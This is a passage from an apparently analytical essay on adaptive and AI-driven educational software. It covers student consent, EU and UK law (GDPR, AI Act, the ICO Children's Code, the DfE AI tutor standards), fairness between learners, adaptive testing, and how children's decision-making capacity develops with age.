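These results are encouraging for honest universities, but they don't show that people who kept the default agreed with it. They may have approved of it, or they may have been unable to resist its influence despite knowing about it. The same doubt would apply to students who kept a course website's default order after reading the reasons for it.

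Neither experiment was about studying, and neither used a system that adapts to each person. A reminder also differs from a default because the student can already see it, though she can't see why she received it. A university could easily tell her by adding a sentence such as "We send this to everyone who has attended less than 60 percent of classes." With an adaptive system, the university would have more to explain, for example that the system chose six o'clock because she usually responds then.

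In *Towards More Transparency in Learning Analytics*, Sepp (2025) tested how students react to notices about data collection. At an Australian university, 187 students read one of three versions of a notice from an invented university. One was vague, one listed in words what the university collected, and one presented the same list with icons, like a food nutrition label. Students then rated whether the university collected each of 18 kinds of data, from 1 (sure it did not) to 5 (sure it did). The average was 3.3 after the vague notice, 4.1 after the detailed text and 3.9 after the label. The difference between the two detailed versions could easily be due to chance.

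The detailed notices did not make students significantly more or less willing to accept the data collection, and did little to explain its purpose. When asked whether they clearly understood why the university collected the data, students averaged 3.1 out of 5 after the vague notice and 3.2 after either detailed one. A student who knows that the university records when she opens a forum post, but not how it uses the record, is only partly informed. In all three groups, students tended to want to choose whether to opt in or out.

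Sepp's result looks very different from the sharp drop in ratings that Han and colleagues found when they mentioned sensing. Students may be reacting to what a university discloses rather than to disclosure itself, since they already expect a website to log their clicks but not to read their faces. The studies also differed in other ways, and each of Sepp's students saw only one notice, so they had nothing to compare it with.

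More than half of Sepp's students wanted universities to inform them at several points. Han and colleagues similarly suggest asking for consent during use, for example before a difficult task. If the requests came too often, students would click "yes" just to get back to work. It would be more sensible to ask when something important changes, such as the first time the software would contact a teacher.

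### What EU law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, provides six legal grounds for using personal data. Consent is only one of them, and a public university can often rely instead on a task in the public interest. Havinen and colleagues describe the GDPR as requiring people to decide before anyone collects their data, but that is true only when an organisation relies on consent.

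If a university relies on consent, a student must give it freely, for a specific purpose and with the relevant information, and must be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it. For younger children, some online services need a parent's consent instead. According to the regulation's preamble, consent is not a valid ground where a clear imbalance of power makes it unlikely to be free, particularly when a public authority is asking. The same worry arises when the institution asking for consent also grades the student.

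A university that relies on the public interest as its legal basis for using a student's data does not need her consent, but she can object for reasons connected with her own situation. The university must then stop using her data in that way unless it has compelling grounds to continue. In practice this is a kind of opt-out, though she may have to explain her reasons.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can also demand that a human reconsider the decision. A reminder or a hint is far too minor to fall under this rule. Jones reports that some American advising systems block students from registering for courses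 if they stray from their planned path and do not return to it. An automatic block like that could well fall under the rule in Europe. Having a member of staff approve each decision does not always avoid the rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A risk score that advisers nearly always follow might raise the same problem.

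The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates the systems themselves. Its main rules for education are these:

| Practice | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation, or exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation | Banned | 2 February 2025 |
| Inferring students' emotions in schools and universities | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
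| Chatbots and other AI that people interact with | People must know that it is AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Deciding on admission, evaluating learning, determining a student's level, or detecting cheating in tests | "High-risk": allowed under strict conditions | 2 December 2027 |

The ban on manipulation will rarely affect ordinary nudges. It covers hidden, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and are likely to cause significant harm. Even giving a student a false early deadline would probably fall outside the ban, because handing in an essay two days early is unlikely to cause significant harm.

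The ban on inferring emotions applies directly to the face-reading system in Han and colleagues' videos. Han and colleagues describe such systems as high-risk under the Act, but the European Commission's *AI Act* lists emotion recognition in education among the prohibited practices. The gaze-tracking system is harder to classify, because attention is not obviously an emotion, yet students disliked it just as much. The Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so software may still infer frustration from what a student writes.

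This ban applies even when a student consents, so it is arguably a little paternalistic towards an adult who wants her university's tutor to read her face. Its defenders can reply that it mainly protects other students, who could not freely refuse. The Act's preamble similarly refers to the imbalance of power in education.

It is less clear which teaching software is high-risk. The category for evaluating learning includes cases where the results are "used to steer the learning process" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*), which seems to describe adaptive sequencing. The examples in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* suggest a narrower reading. A learning assistant is high-risk if teachers use its reports to help decide grades. A companion that adapts lessons for students with dyslexia or autism is not high-risk if nobody uses it to grade students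 or assess their learning. A language app that people choose to use for themselves, without earning a qualification, is not high-risk either.

An adaptive system that estimates mastery but never affects grades falls somewhere between these examples, as does a course recommender like Degree Compass. The Commission excludes tools that base their advice on interests and goals students enter themselves, but Degree Compass uses the university's records. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, are meant to help with such cases.

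Schools and universities that use a high-risk system will have to appoint competent people to oversee it, and tell students when it makes or helps to make decisions about them. The Act does not give students a general right to opt out. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

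## Learners who feel unfairly favoured or disadvantaged

A student can consent to everything software does with her data and still object to what it does for the person sitting next to her. Personalised systems treat classmates differently by design, and students can complain about this in at least four ways:

| Complaint | Principle | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| "A classmate got more help than I did" | Equal treatment | A relevant difference between the two students, or the same help on request |
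| "I was given easier work, so I had fewer chances" | Equal opportunity | A real chance to attempt harder work |
| "The system misjudged me" | Accuracy | A correction, and a way to show what she can do |
| "I got help I did not earn" | Desert | Evidence that the result is her own work, or removal of the advantage |

A pupil may accept that the software estimated her level correctly and still object that she never gets to try anything harder. Giving everyone the same work can also be unfair. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (2022) defines an equitable tutor as one with which every student masters every skill in as few exercises as possible. Because students learn at different speeds, only a tutor that adapts to them can meet this definition.

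### When a classmate gets more help

Learners can be treated equally without getting identical help. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, discuss a definition of fairness as treating similar people similarly, and point out that it is hard to say which similarities count. Most people would agree that a pupil who can barely read has a better claim to a teacher's time than one whose parents complain loudly. It is harder to compare a pupil who is behind because she was ill with one who is behind because she did no work, and software often can't tell them apart.

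Pupils disagree about whether a struggling classmate should get extra help. In *The potential determinants of young peoples' sense of justice*, Gorard reports a 2006–08 survey of 12,575 pupils aged about 14 in five European countries. Pupils were asked whether a teacher should give extra help to a classmate who had difficulty reading, even if the others got less attention. Overall, 52 percent agreed, ranging from 36 percent in Italy to 72 percent in England, and most of the rest wanted equal attention for everyone. Pupils who had good friends at school, or who thought their teachers cared about their well-being, were more willing to let a classmate have the help.

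German university students rated support as fairer when it was open to everyone. Lünich, Keller and Marcinkowski (2023), in *Fairness of Academic Performance Prediction for the Distribution of Support Measures*, asked 1,378 of them to imagine a university that could not afford to support all its students. Either staff or an AI system predicted how well each student would do. The university then let all students sign up for support, only those predicted to do poorly, or only those predicted to do well. Each participant read one version and rated its fairness from 1 to 5. Open sign-up scored about 3.3, support for weak students about 2.85 and support for strong students about 2.7. Ratings did not differ significantly between staff and AI predictions.

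This result is weaker evidence against need-based help than it seems. "Everyone can sign up" leaves open who gets a place if too many people do, so students may have valued the right to apply more than equal shares. A university that opens its support to everyone could also still use predictions to decide whom to invite personally, although Lünich and colleagues reason that it would have little use for them. A student who complained that a classmate was getting more help could then ask for the same.

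Teachers don't divide their attention equally either. *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* (2026) found that teachers in the classrooms it analysed kept returning to pupils they had already helped, although the effects on learning and disengagement soon faded. The teachers said that fairness did not necessarily mean equal time for everyone. The records can't show whether these pupils needed them most. Still, a school should compare an AI tutor with how its teachers actually divide their time, which may be far from equal.

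Students may accept different treatment more readily if everyone gets the same amount of something important. *Implementation of Split Deadlines in a Large CS1 Course* (2026) describes a programming course that staggered its deadlines to shorten the queues for help. About a quarter of the students who explained why they thought this was fair said that everyone had the same amount of time, which was one of the most common reasons. Students who thought the policy worked were also more likely to think it fair.

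### What students and staff want from targeted support

*Empowering learners with personalised learning approaches?* (Tsai, Perrotta and Gašević, 2020) reports on discussions with 26 students in six groups and 18 teaching staff in five, all at one British university that had only begun to adopt learning analytics. They discussed how the university already used data and what they hoped or feared it would do next.

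Most students liked the idea of personalised support. One student with autism spectrum disorder had felt isolated and "overwhelmed by lots of information", and could not work out what was useful. Another suggested emailing students who lived at home about how to get involved. But one student objected to personalising the university's services because "we want to have equal access", though the same student was happy for the university to use school records to tailor support at the start of a degree. A lecturer also worried about putting "much more effort" into one group than the rest, and thought the freedom to fail was part of education.

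Staff were more protective of students' independence than the students were. One student said that "sometimes freedom just makes you lost" and wanted instructors to show the best route to a career. Lecturers worried about spoon-feeding, and one argued that telling a student she needs a remedial class takes away some of her agency. She may therefore feel labelled by a class that her classmates see as a privilege.

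These students, too, knew little about what happened to their data. This matters for fairness because a student can't question her classmates getting different support if she doesn't know about it.

Tsai and colleagues conclude that universities should not assume that learning analytics empowers students. They recommend basing interventions on research into learning, using the technology to support rather than replace human contact, and involving students and staff in the design. The study helps identify what people disagree about, but a sample of 44 volunteers at one university can't show how common each view is.

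### Two tools with the same average gain

Suppose a school can afford only one of two AI tutors. The general tool raises every pupil's score by 0.10 SD. The targeted tool raises the weaker half's scores by 0.20 SD and doesn't change the stronger half's. If scores follow a bell curve, the averages of the two halves start about 1.60 SD apart.

| | General tool | Targeted tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gain for the weaker half | 0.10 SD | 0.20 SD |
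| Gain for the stronger half | 0.10 SD | 0 |
| Average gain | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Gap between the halves afterwards | 1.60 SD | 1.40 SD |

Kizilcec and Lee would say that the general tool achieves equality, because both halves benefit by the same amount, and the targeted tool achieves equity, because it narrows the gap. They report that most studies of educational technology have found neither, because the advantaged group gained more, which widened the gap.

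If the school buys the general tool, a weaker pupil can complain that another tool would have helped her twice as much. If it buys the targeted tool, a stronger pupil can complain that she gets nothing. The stronger pupil's complaint is more serious if the school does not let her use the tool. If she can use it but doesn't benefit, the school has treated her equally, and she can object only to how it spent the money. In Taipei, everyone in the adaptive group used the adaptive software but beginners gained most, which is close to this second case. At Maryland, by contrast, the AI assistant may have widened a gap, because the estimated fall in grades was larger for students who were the first in their family to go to university.

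Pupils just above the middle have the best case against the targeted tool. For example, a pupil who starts 0.05 SD below the dividing line gains from the tool and finishes 0.10 SD ahead of one who started 0.05 SD above it and gained nothing. If they are competing for the last place in an advanced class, the first pupil gets it because the school drew a line between two very similar pupils.

A school could avoid a sharp cutoff by reducing the help gradually. Suppose the gain falls steadily with rank, from 0.20 SD for the weakest pupil to nothing for the strongest. The average gain is still 0.10 SD, and pupils with adjacent ranks get almost the same benefit. But the weaker half gains 0.15 SD on average and the stronger half 0.05 SD, so the gap narrows by 0.10 SD instead of 0.20 SD. The school has to decide whether avoiding an arbitrary cutoff is worth losing half of the narrowing.

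### How a system keeps a student on easier work

A system can deny a student opportunities even if nobody intends it to. Suppose software assigns a student either standard or challenging problems each week and is designed to maximise correct answers. It predicts that she will get 85 percent of the standard problems right and 40 percent of the challenging ones, so it assigns the standard set. The next week it still has no data on how she does on challenging problems, so it makes the same choice. By spring she has had much less practice at them than her classmates, and even if the 40 percent prediction was too low in September, it may now be accurate.

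The cause is the software's goal, which Kizilcec and Lee identify as especially influential because it determines what the system optimises. Suppose instead that the software tried to maximise learning, and she learned three times as much from solving a challenging problem as from a standard one. A challenging problem would then be worth 0.40 × 3 = 1.2 on average, against 0.85 for a standard one, and the software would choose the challenging set. But as with reminders, designers may prefer a goal that gives them quick results.

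The data can cause the same harm. Kizilcec and Lee give the example of a college admissions model that uses grades from Advanced Placement courses, university-level courses taught in American high schools. Applicants whose schools don't offer these courses have no such grades, so the model may treat a lack of opportunity as a lack of ability. A course recommender trained on similar records could make the same mistake and steer these students away from advanced courses once they have access to them.

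One remedy is to give every student a minimum share of challenging problems, such as one in five. This gives students practice and tests the software's prediction. Suppose a student gets seven of her first ten challenging problems right. If her true success rate were 40 percent, she would do that well only about one time in 20, so the software should raise its estimate.

Too much difficult work can discourage students. Most adaptive tests choose questions that each person has about a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, because this measures ability with the fewest questions. *The impacts of computer adaptive testing from a variety of perspectives* (Kimura, 2017) reports a survey in which about 90 percent of test-takers found such a test difficult and about 60 percent felt discouraged or unsatisfied. Raising the chance of a correct answer to 80 percent meant using 25 questions instead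 of 16 for the same precision. A practice tool doesn't need to measure ability as precisely, so it can mix challenging problems with easier ones and offer help.

Students also need a way to appeal. Borchers and colleagues' questions about who can start, veto or override a decision are a good guide to designing one. A student could start a challenging set whenever she likes, and her teacher could overrule the software's choice. But appeals mainly help confident students. Someone who has done easy work all year may believe it is all she can do, so the school also needs the minimum for everyone.

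Visible reasons make it easier to appeal. If the software writes "You are getting these because you missed four of the last six questions on fractions", the student can object that she misread the instructions. Explanations may also make students more positive about automated decisions. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), students who knew more about an automatic marking system wrote longer and kinder comments about it. Kinder comments aren't evidence that the marks were fairer, and a reassuring explanation might make students less likely to challenge a mistake. It would be better to judge explanations by how many errors they help students catch.

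### When the system is wrong about a student

The many wrong risk flags in the university trials suggest that any system will misjudge some students. These errors are worse if they fall mostly on one group. Herrmann and Weigert's *AI-based prediction of academic success* (2024) compared several algorithms and found that their predictions were significantly less accurate for non-traditional students. The study included too few of these students to show whether the predictions were mostly too high or too low. Han and colleagues cite research in which automated essay markers gave Black students lower scores than white students for equivalent work.

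An overall accuracy figure can hide this problem. Suppose a model predicts correctly for 88 percent of 900 students who came straight from school and 58 percent of 100 who did not. It is correct for 850 of the 1,000, so the vendor can call it 85 percent accurate. A university can find the problem by checking each group separately, which researchers call "slicing analysis". Tsai and colleagues mention this method but warn against treating fairness as a property of the model alone. A model may predict equally well for rich and poor students and still lead to unfair decisions, for example if the university uses it to turn away poor students whose schools taught them badly.

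Individual students need a remedy too. In 2020, the UK cancelled its A-level exams for school leavers because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to predict pupils' grades. Lünich and colleagues recount that the algorithm disadvantaged pupils from poorer families compared with those at private schools, and that the authorities dropped it after massive protests. A pupil who received too low a grade needed someone to look at her own work. Better average accuracy would not have satisfied her, because she had never had the chance to sit the exam.

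A fair hearing also matters to students in its own right. Rasooli, DeLuca and colleagues (2019), in *Students' Critical Incidents of Fairness in Classroom Assessment*, asked university students to describe fair and unfair experiences of assessment. The students described the procedures and how people had treated them, as well as the results. A student who loses an appeal may therefore still feel that the university treated her fairly if somebody listened and gave reasons.

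### Help that a student did not earn

Some students may feel uneasy because the system favours them, but there is little evidence about this. Gorard asked about help for a classmate, and Lünich and colleagues asked about an imaginary university, so neither result shows how students feel about their own advantages. There is also little direct evidence on how students judge extra hints for some classmates or unequal access to AI tutors. The best response to unease about being favoured depends on where the advantage came from and what the student did with it.

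If a student got extra hints because she was behind and then passed an exam without them, she has little reason to feel guilty. She learned the material, just as her classmates did with help from teachers, parents and friends. Refusing the hints would have helped nobody, unless providing them used up something scarce, such as a tutor's time.

Her unease is more reasonable if the advantage came from money, for example if her parents pay for a better AI tutor than her classmates can afford. She has still earned her knowledge, but her classmates did not have the same opportunity. Her school could offer the tutor to everyone, but some pupils may still benefit more than others. In a randomised experiment with 318 university students, *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) found that how much students benefited from AI help was linked to how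 they used it. Active and critical use seemed to explain much of the advantage of students who had more prior knowledge or came from higher-ranked universities. Schools may therefore have to teach pupils how to use an AI tutor as well as pay for it.

The complaint of unfairness is strongest when AI has done part of the work that earned a mark. Many pupils in Gorard's survey wanted marks to reflect the quality of their work or their effort, and a mark for text the AI wrote reflects neither. The student could say which part the AI wrote, or do a similar task without AI.

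### Practice and graded work

Unequal help matters more in graded work than in practice because people use grades to compare students. If one student gets ten extra hints while practising, her classmates usually lose nothing. But if a hint on a graded test raises her score from 60 to 70, the grade no longer shows what she can do alone, and a classmate may lose a scholarship to her.

Even young children consider the situation when judging whether help is fair. In Thorkildsen's *Children's pluralistic conceptions of the justice of social practices*, first, third and fifth graders judged the fairness of more able children helping less able ones differently for learning, a contest and a test. In *Justice in the classroom* (Thorkildsen, 1989), students aged 6 to 29 compared five common classroom practices, and those at every level of schooling judged peer tutoring the fairest.

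A sensible rule is to let software vary its help freely during practice but give everyone the same help in graded work. Exceptions should remove obstacles unrelated to what the work measures, such as small print for a pupil with poor eyesight.

Adaptive tests are harder to fit into this rule because they are graded but give people different questions. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) describes a shift among testing experts from treating everyone the same towards treating people according to their needs. *A narrative review of adaptive testing and its application to medical education* argues that different questions can be fairer than identical ones, especially if repeated personalised tests give every candidate a better chance to show they have met all the objectives.

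The SAT, an American university entrance test, shows how adapting a test to students can disadvantage some of them. Each of its two sections has two parts, and students who do well in the first part get a harder second part. College Board tells students in *What is Digital SAT Adaptive Testing?* that easier questions will not put them at a disadvantage. But according to its *How Are Scores Calculated?*, students with the easier second part can score only slightly above 530 in maths, the benchmark for college readiness, while those with the harder part can score up to 800. A student who does badly in the first part because of nerves therefore cannot get a top score, however well she does in the second.

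The College Board replies that a couple of mistakes ruled out a perfect score even on the old paper test. That is true, but a student with a weak first half could still attempt the hardest questions in the second. The limit may still be accurate for most students, since few who need the easier part would have scored near 800. *The digital SAT did not pass the test*, an opinion piece in the school newspaper Wayland Student Press, also complains that the College Board does not say how many correct answers lead to the harder part. Without that number, a student can't tell whether she narrowly missed the harder part.

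In *Computer Adaptive vs. Non-adaptive Medical Progress Testing*, Van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2024) had 1,432 Dutch medical students take both an adaptive test and the usual non-adaptive one. Results on the two tests were closely correlated overall (0.83) but less so among first-year students (0.51), so the choice of test could change where many of them ranked.

Of the 526 students who completed a questionnaire, almost 80 percent found the adaptive test harder, and 24 percent thought it suited their level better. Students often complained that they could not return to earlier questions and found it harder to tell how they were doing. The study does not report whether students thought the adaptive test was fair. An adaptive test feels difficult to strong students because it gives them difficult questions, so these ratings don't show whether students considered it fair.

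### Whether trials wrong the students left out

A randomised trial gives classmates different help regardless of need or merit. A student assigned to the group without the new tutor could reasonably ask why she should miss out. The usual answer is that everyone had the same chance of getting the tutor, and nobody yet knew whether it would help. In the Maryland trial, the students left out did better, as classes without the AI assistant got higher grades.

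This answer is convincing only while there is real doubt about whether a tutor works. If good evidence already shows that it does, withholding the tutor from some students needs another justification, such as a shortage of places. The comparison group should also get the school's usual teaching, not something worse. Students should know about the trial if it could affect their grades, since some would not want to take the risk.

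When places are scarce, a lottery can be fair because it treats pupils with equal claims equally. But pupils' claims are often unequal. If a school has 50 places with a human tutor and 100 applicants, it could give 20 places to the pupils in most difficulty and draw lots for the other 30. A trial based on that lottery would cover only the remaining 80 pupils, so it would not measure how well tutoring works for those who need it most.

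Researchers can also give the comparison group the tutor later. This reduces the unfairness, but the tutor may come too late for pupils with an exam in June. Researchers also can't measure long-term effects, because after a term everyone has had the tutor.

Van Wijk and colleagues counted only the better of each volunteer's two test results, so nobody could lose marks by trying the adaptive test. But volunteers had two chances to do well, while students who took only the usual test had one. Some of those students had turned down the offer. Students at other medical schools could complain about unequal treatment, because logistical problems or a lack of exam board approval kept them from taking part on the same terms. Not counting the adaptive test at all would have removed the volunteers' advantage, but they might then have put less effort into it, making the comparison less reliable.

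## How the balance changes with age

The Dutch medical students who turned down the adaptive test were adults, and their university had to accept their decision. A school can require an eight-year-old to do fractions even if she would rather not, because she can't yet picture how not knowing them will affect her at fifteen and may not realise how little she knows. Even John Stuart Mill, a famous opponent of paternalism, applied his principle only to people "in the maturity of their faculties". But children mature partly by making decisions and seeing how they turn out. If software made every decision about a child's learning until she was 18, she would then have to make those decisions herself with almost no practice.

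The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* describes two theories of rights that treat this problem differently. In the will theory, having a right means being able to enforce another person's duty or release them from it. A small child can do neither, so it is hard to explain how she could have any rights under this theory. In the interest theory, a right protects an interest that is important enough to put other people under a duty. This theory fits teaching software better, because under it an eight-year-old can have a right to good teaching without a right to choose her exercises. She also gains an interest in choosing once she understands the options, which will happen years earlier for tonight's exercises than for her exam subjects.

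### Keeping a child's future open

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future". *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains the underlying distinction between rights that children have because they depend on others, such as those to food and shelter, and adult rights that somebody holds in trust until the child grows up. Rights held in trust can be violated long before the child could use them. For example, cutting off a baby's legs violates her future right to walk. Feinberg compares the adults in charge to trustees who protect the child's future choices, partly from the child herself.

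This right can support steering as well as limit it. It justifies making an eight-year-old learn fractions, because she will have fewer options without them. It also counts against software that uses a child's early results to close off options.

School mathematics in England shows how an early decision can close off later options. Pupils take either a foundation or a higher maths exam at 16. The top grade on the foundation paper is 5, but many schools require at least a 6 for advanced maths, which most engineering degrees require. Suppose software puts eight-year-olds on a standard or an advanced path, wrongly places 100 of them on the standard one, and reviews each child once a year. If each review moves up 10 percent of those still misplaced, 53 will remain on the wrong path after six reviews, at age 14. If each review moves up half, only one or two will. A school should therefore ask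 how often children change paths, as well as how accurate the first placement is.

The philosopher Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that nobody can keep every future open. A child who practises the violin for two hours a day has less time for football, and one who tries everything may never become good at anything. This is a fair objection to maximising the number of options, but it is less of a problem if trustees concentrate on options that are hard to reopen. Someone can take up football for fun at 25, but a person who stopped learning maths at 12 will find it much harder to become an engineer.

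### Evolving capacities

The 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which covers people under 18, addresses who should decide while a child is growing up. Under Article 5, parents may direct and guide a child "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". Article 12 gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them on matters that affect her. Adults must give those views due weight according to her age and maturity, but they don't have to follow them.

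Under this principle, a child would take over the choice between the two maths paths from her teacher in stages. When she is eight, the teacher could choose the path after asking her how she finds the work. At eleven, she could see which path she is on and try the harder problems whenever she liked. At fourteen, she could choose the path herself after her teacher had explained what each one leads to.

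The two principles conflict when a capable fourteen-year-old wants to give up advanced maths. Feinberg's trustee would want to keep her in the class, while Article 12 gives her wish considerable weight. The school could let her move down for a term and hold her place, which respects her decision while keeping it reversible. Once the school can no longer hold the place, it has to choose between the two principles. The case for overriding her is then stronger than it would be for a twenty-year-old making the same choice, but weaker than for an eight-year-old.

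### How well people judge what they know

Young children greatly overestimate their abilities. In a 1970 study by John Flavell and colleagues, American children predicted how many pictures, up to ten, they could remember in order. Nursery-school children predicted 7.2 on average and remembered 3.5. Fourth graders, aged about nine or ten, predicted 6.1 and remembered 5.5.

Yet young children have some sense of when they need help. Coughlin, Hembacher and colleagues (2015) found in *Introspection on Uncertainty and Judicious Help-Seeking During the Preschool Years* that children aged three to five asked for help more often when they felt unsure.

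Children seem to learn to judge what they know before they learn to act on that judgement. *Metacognition and Control of Study Choice in Children* (Metcalfe and Finn, 2013) compared third graders, aged about eight or nine, with fifth graders, aged about ten or eleven. Both groups could tell fairly well which items they had learned, but only the fifth graders used this knowledge effectively to choose what to study again. Software for eight-year-olds could therefore ask "Do you know this one?" and use the answer to choose the next exercise for the child.

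Judgement keeps improving during the teenage years. *The Development of Metacognitive Ability in Adolescence* (Weil et al., 2013) gave people aged 11 to 41 a simple visual task and asked how confident they were in each answer. The match between confidence and accuracy improved through adolescence and then levelled off. *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle et al., 2019) tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Reasoning reached adult levels at about 16, but self-restraint continued to develop after 18. A sixteen-year-old may therefore be able to write a sensible revision plan but be worse than an adult at following it.

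Teenagers often use help badly too. *Toward Meta-Cognitive Tutoring* (Aleven, McLaren and colleagues, 2006) compared high-school students' behaviour in a geometry tutor with a model of good help-seeking. More than 70 percent of the students' actions departed from the model, but the model was strict, and some departures may have been reasonable shortcuts.

Adults often misjudge their own abilities and learning. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses covering areas from academic ability to sport. The average correlation between people's ratings of their ability and their actual performance was 0.29, so the ratings accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in performance. University students have also misjudged which lessons taught them most, much as pupils aged 12 and 13 misjudged maths worksheets. If poor self-knowledge alone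 justified steering, it would justify steering nearly everyone, so the argument from age needs further grounds, such as a child's inability to foresee consequences and her parents' and teachers' responsibility for her.

None of these studies shows at what age a learner should take over from software. The tasks include remembering pictures, judging images and solving geometry problems, and a child may have good judgement in one but not another. Studies of different ages usually differ in tool and subject as well. In the trials described earlier, teenagers learned Python or physics, undergraduates received emails about attendance, and adults learned linear algebra. If adaptive exercises help 15-year-olds and emails do nothing for 20-year-olds, the difference may not be due to age. To isolate age, researchers would have to give several age groups the same tool in a subject that is equally new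 to all of them. Even then, the groups would differ in more than age, because the 30-year-olds would have volunteered and the eight-year-olds would have been signed up by their school.

### International and UK rules on steering children

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children’s rights*, dated 2 March 2021, interprets the Convention for digital technology. It is guidance for governments and does not directly bind companies. Four of its paragraphs matter most for teaching software:

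- Paragraph 19 describes evolving capacities as an "enabling principle", which concerns how children gradually gain competence, understanding and agency.
- Paragraph 62 asks governments to ensure that automated systems do not influence children's behaviour or emotions, or limit their opportunities or development.
- Paragraph 76 requires parents' monitoring to be proportionate and to fit the child's evolving capacities.
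- Paragraph 103 objects to educational technology that records a child's activity and shares it with her parents without her knowledge or consent.

Paragraph 62 makes more sense as a rule against manipulation, the subject of the rest of its text, than when read literally. A literal reading would prohibit any tutor that encourages a child to try again. The paragraph's reference to limiting opportunities clearly applies to software that keeps a child on an easier path.

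The UK has a more detailed but narrow rule about nudges. It is part of the Children's Code of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, which came into force on 2 September 2020 and gave services a year to comply. Standard 13, set out in the ICO's *Nudge techniques*, forbids nudging children to provide unnecessary personal data or turn off privacy protections. An app that nudges a child to do ten more fractions does not break this standard unless it does so to collect more data from her.

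The ICO encourages some other nudges, for example towards taking a break, and recommends a different approach for each age group:

| Age | How to explain privacy settings | Breaks and other healthy habits | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Give rules without explanations | Nudge | Involve them or another trusted adult if the child tries to change a setting |
| 6–9 | Give simple explanations, but keep the rules | Nudge | As for ages 0–5 |
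| 10–12 | Explain risks and encourage a conscious decision | Nudge | Suggest involving them |
| 13–15 | Explain risks and encourage a conscious decision | Suggest | Mention them as a source of support |
| 16–17 | Explain risks and encourage a conscious decision | Suggest | Mention them as a source of support |

This is a kind of fading based on age. Explanations gradually replace rules, and "suggest" replaces "nudge" at 13. Age is a crude measure of ability, but a service can use it without testing every child's judgement.

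According to the ICO's *The Children’s code and education technologies (edtech)*, the Code applies to software that children use through school if they can also get it directly, for example from an app store. It does not apply if they get the software only through school and the company handles their data solely on the school's instructions and for the school's educational purposes. If the company also uses the data for advertising or to develop its own products, the Code can apply, whatever the contract calls the arrangement.

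The Code can therefore leave out software that a child has no power to refuse. The regulator, the ICO, says children often have little choice about school technology, according to *ICO spotlight on edtech*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The case for the exemption is that the school is responsible for what happens to the data and must still obey data protection law. But a school can only supervise uses it knows about. The ICO audited 28 providers in 2024 and 2025 for *Edtech examined* (2026). Nearly three-quarters could not prove that their additional uses of children's data were fair, according to Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools*. Some of the audited providers may be subject to the Code without realising it. The ICO is now working on a separate code for children's data in education.

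### England's standards for AI tutors

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards, updated on 19 January 2026, deal much more directly with teaching. They apply to generative AI products for schools and colleges in England. The update added sections on cognitive development and manipulation, and many of the changes reflect discussions with students, according to *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (Davies, 2026).

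Under the section on cognitive development, a product should by default start with hints or partial steps rather than final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should ask the learner to contribute something and show the full solution only after she has made a genuine attempt. It should also make it harder for her to switch to a mode that gives answers more freely, or require a teacher's approval. The product should detect when she hands over her thinking, for example by pasting in an answer, and tell her teacher how often she does this.

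These defaults are weak paternalism if the learner wants to understand the subject, and the high-school maths experiment with a guarded chatbot partly supports them. But they treat a child of eight the same as a student of 17, who may already know when a full solution would help her. The rule on worked examples is also questionable for beginners, who often learn more from studying a complete solution than from struggling with a problem they don't know how to start. The Department allows exceptions in specific cases, such as reviewing earlier material, and a first encounter with a new method would be another sensible exception.

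The section on manipulation forbids flattery, deception, and pressure to conform, such as telling a pupil that her peers have already finished. Products should not use guilt or fear to motivate her, or threaten her with losing something if she doesn't complete a task. Rewards, such as a completion badge, are acceptable only if they are transparent, low-stakes and educationally justified. Designers should not try to prolong use to increase engagement or revenue. A separate section calls for default time limits, including a hard limit that only staff can lift. It also advises against characters that suggest a personality, so the cartoon teacher in Goblins would probably not meet the English standards.

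The standards are still guidance, but this may change. On 10 November 2026 the Department announced a certification scheme for education technology. Ministers may make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join (Lucas, *Ed tech certification scheme*, 2026). Companies would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children" (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026).

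### What parents and teachers may decide

When a child is too young to decide something, her parents or teachers usually decide for her, and the software should carry out their decisions. Parents know her better and are responsible for her for many years. Teachers know the subject and can compare her with other children of the same age. If a parent wants more practice at home and the teacher thinks the child needs rest, the software can't settle the disagreement with a default or a prediction of her test score. The two adults have to talk, and the software should make it easy to carry out what they decide.

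Adults' authority over a child shrinks as the child grows up. English law recognised this in the 1985 *Gillick* case, when the House of Lords held that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if she understands it well enough. Planning revision is much less serious than medical treatment, so it would be odd to deny a fifteen-year-old any say over her revision plan.

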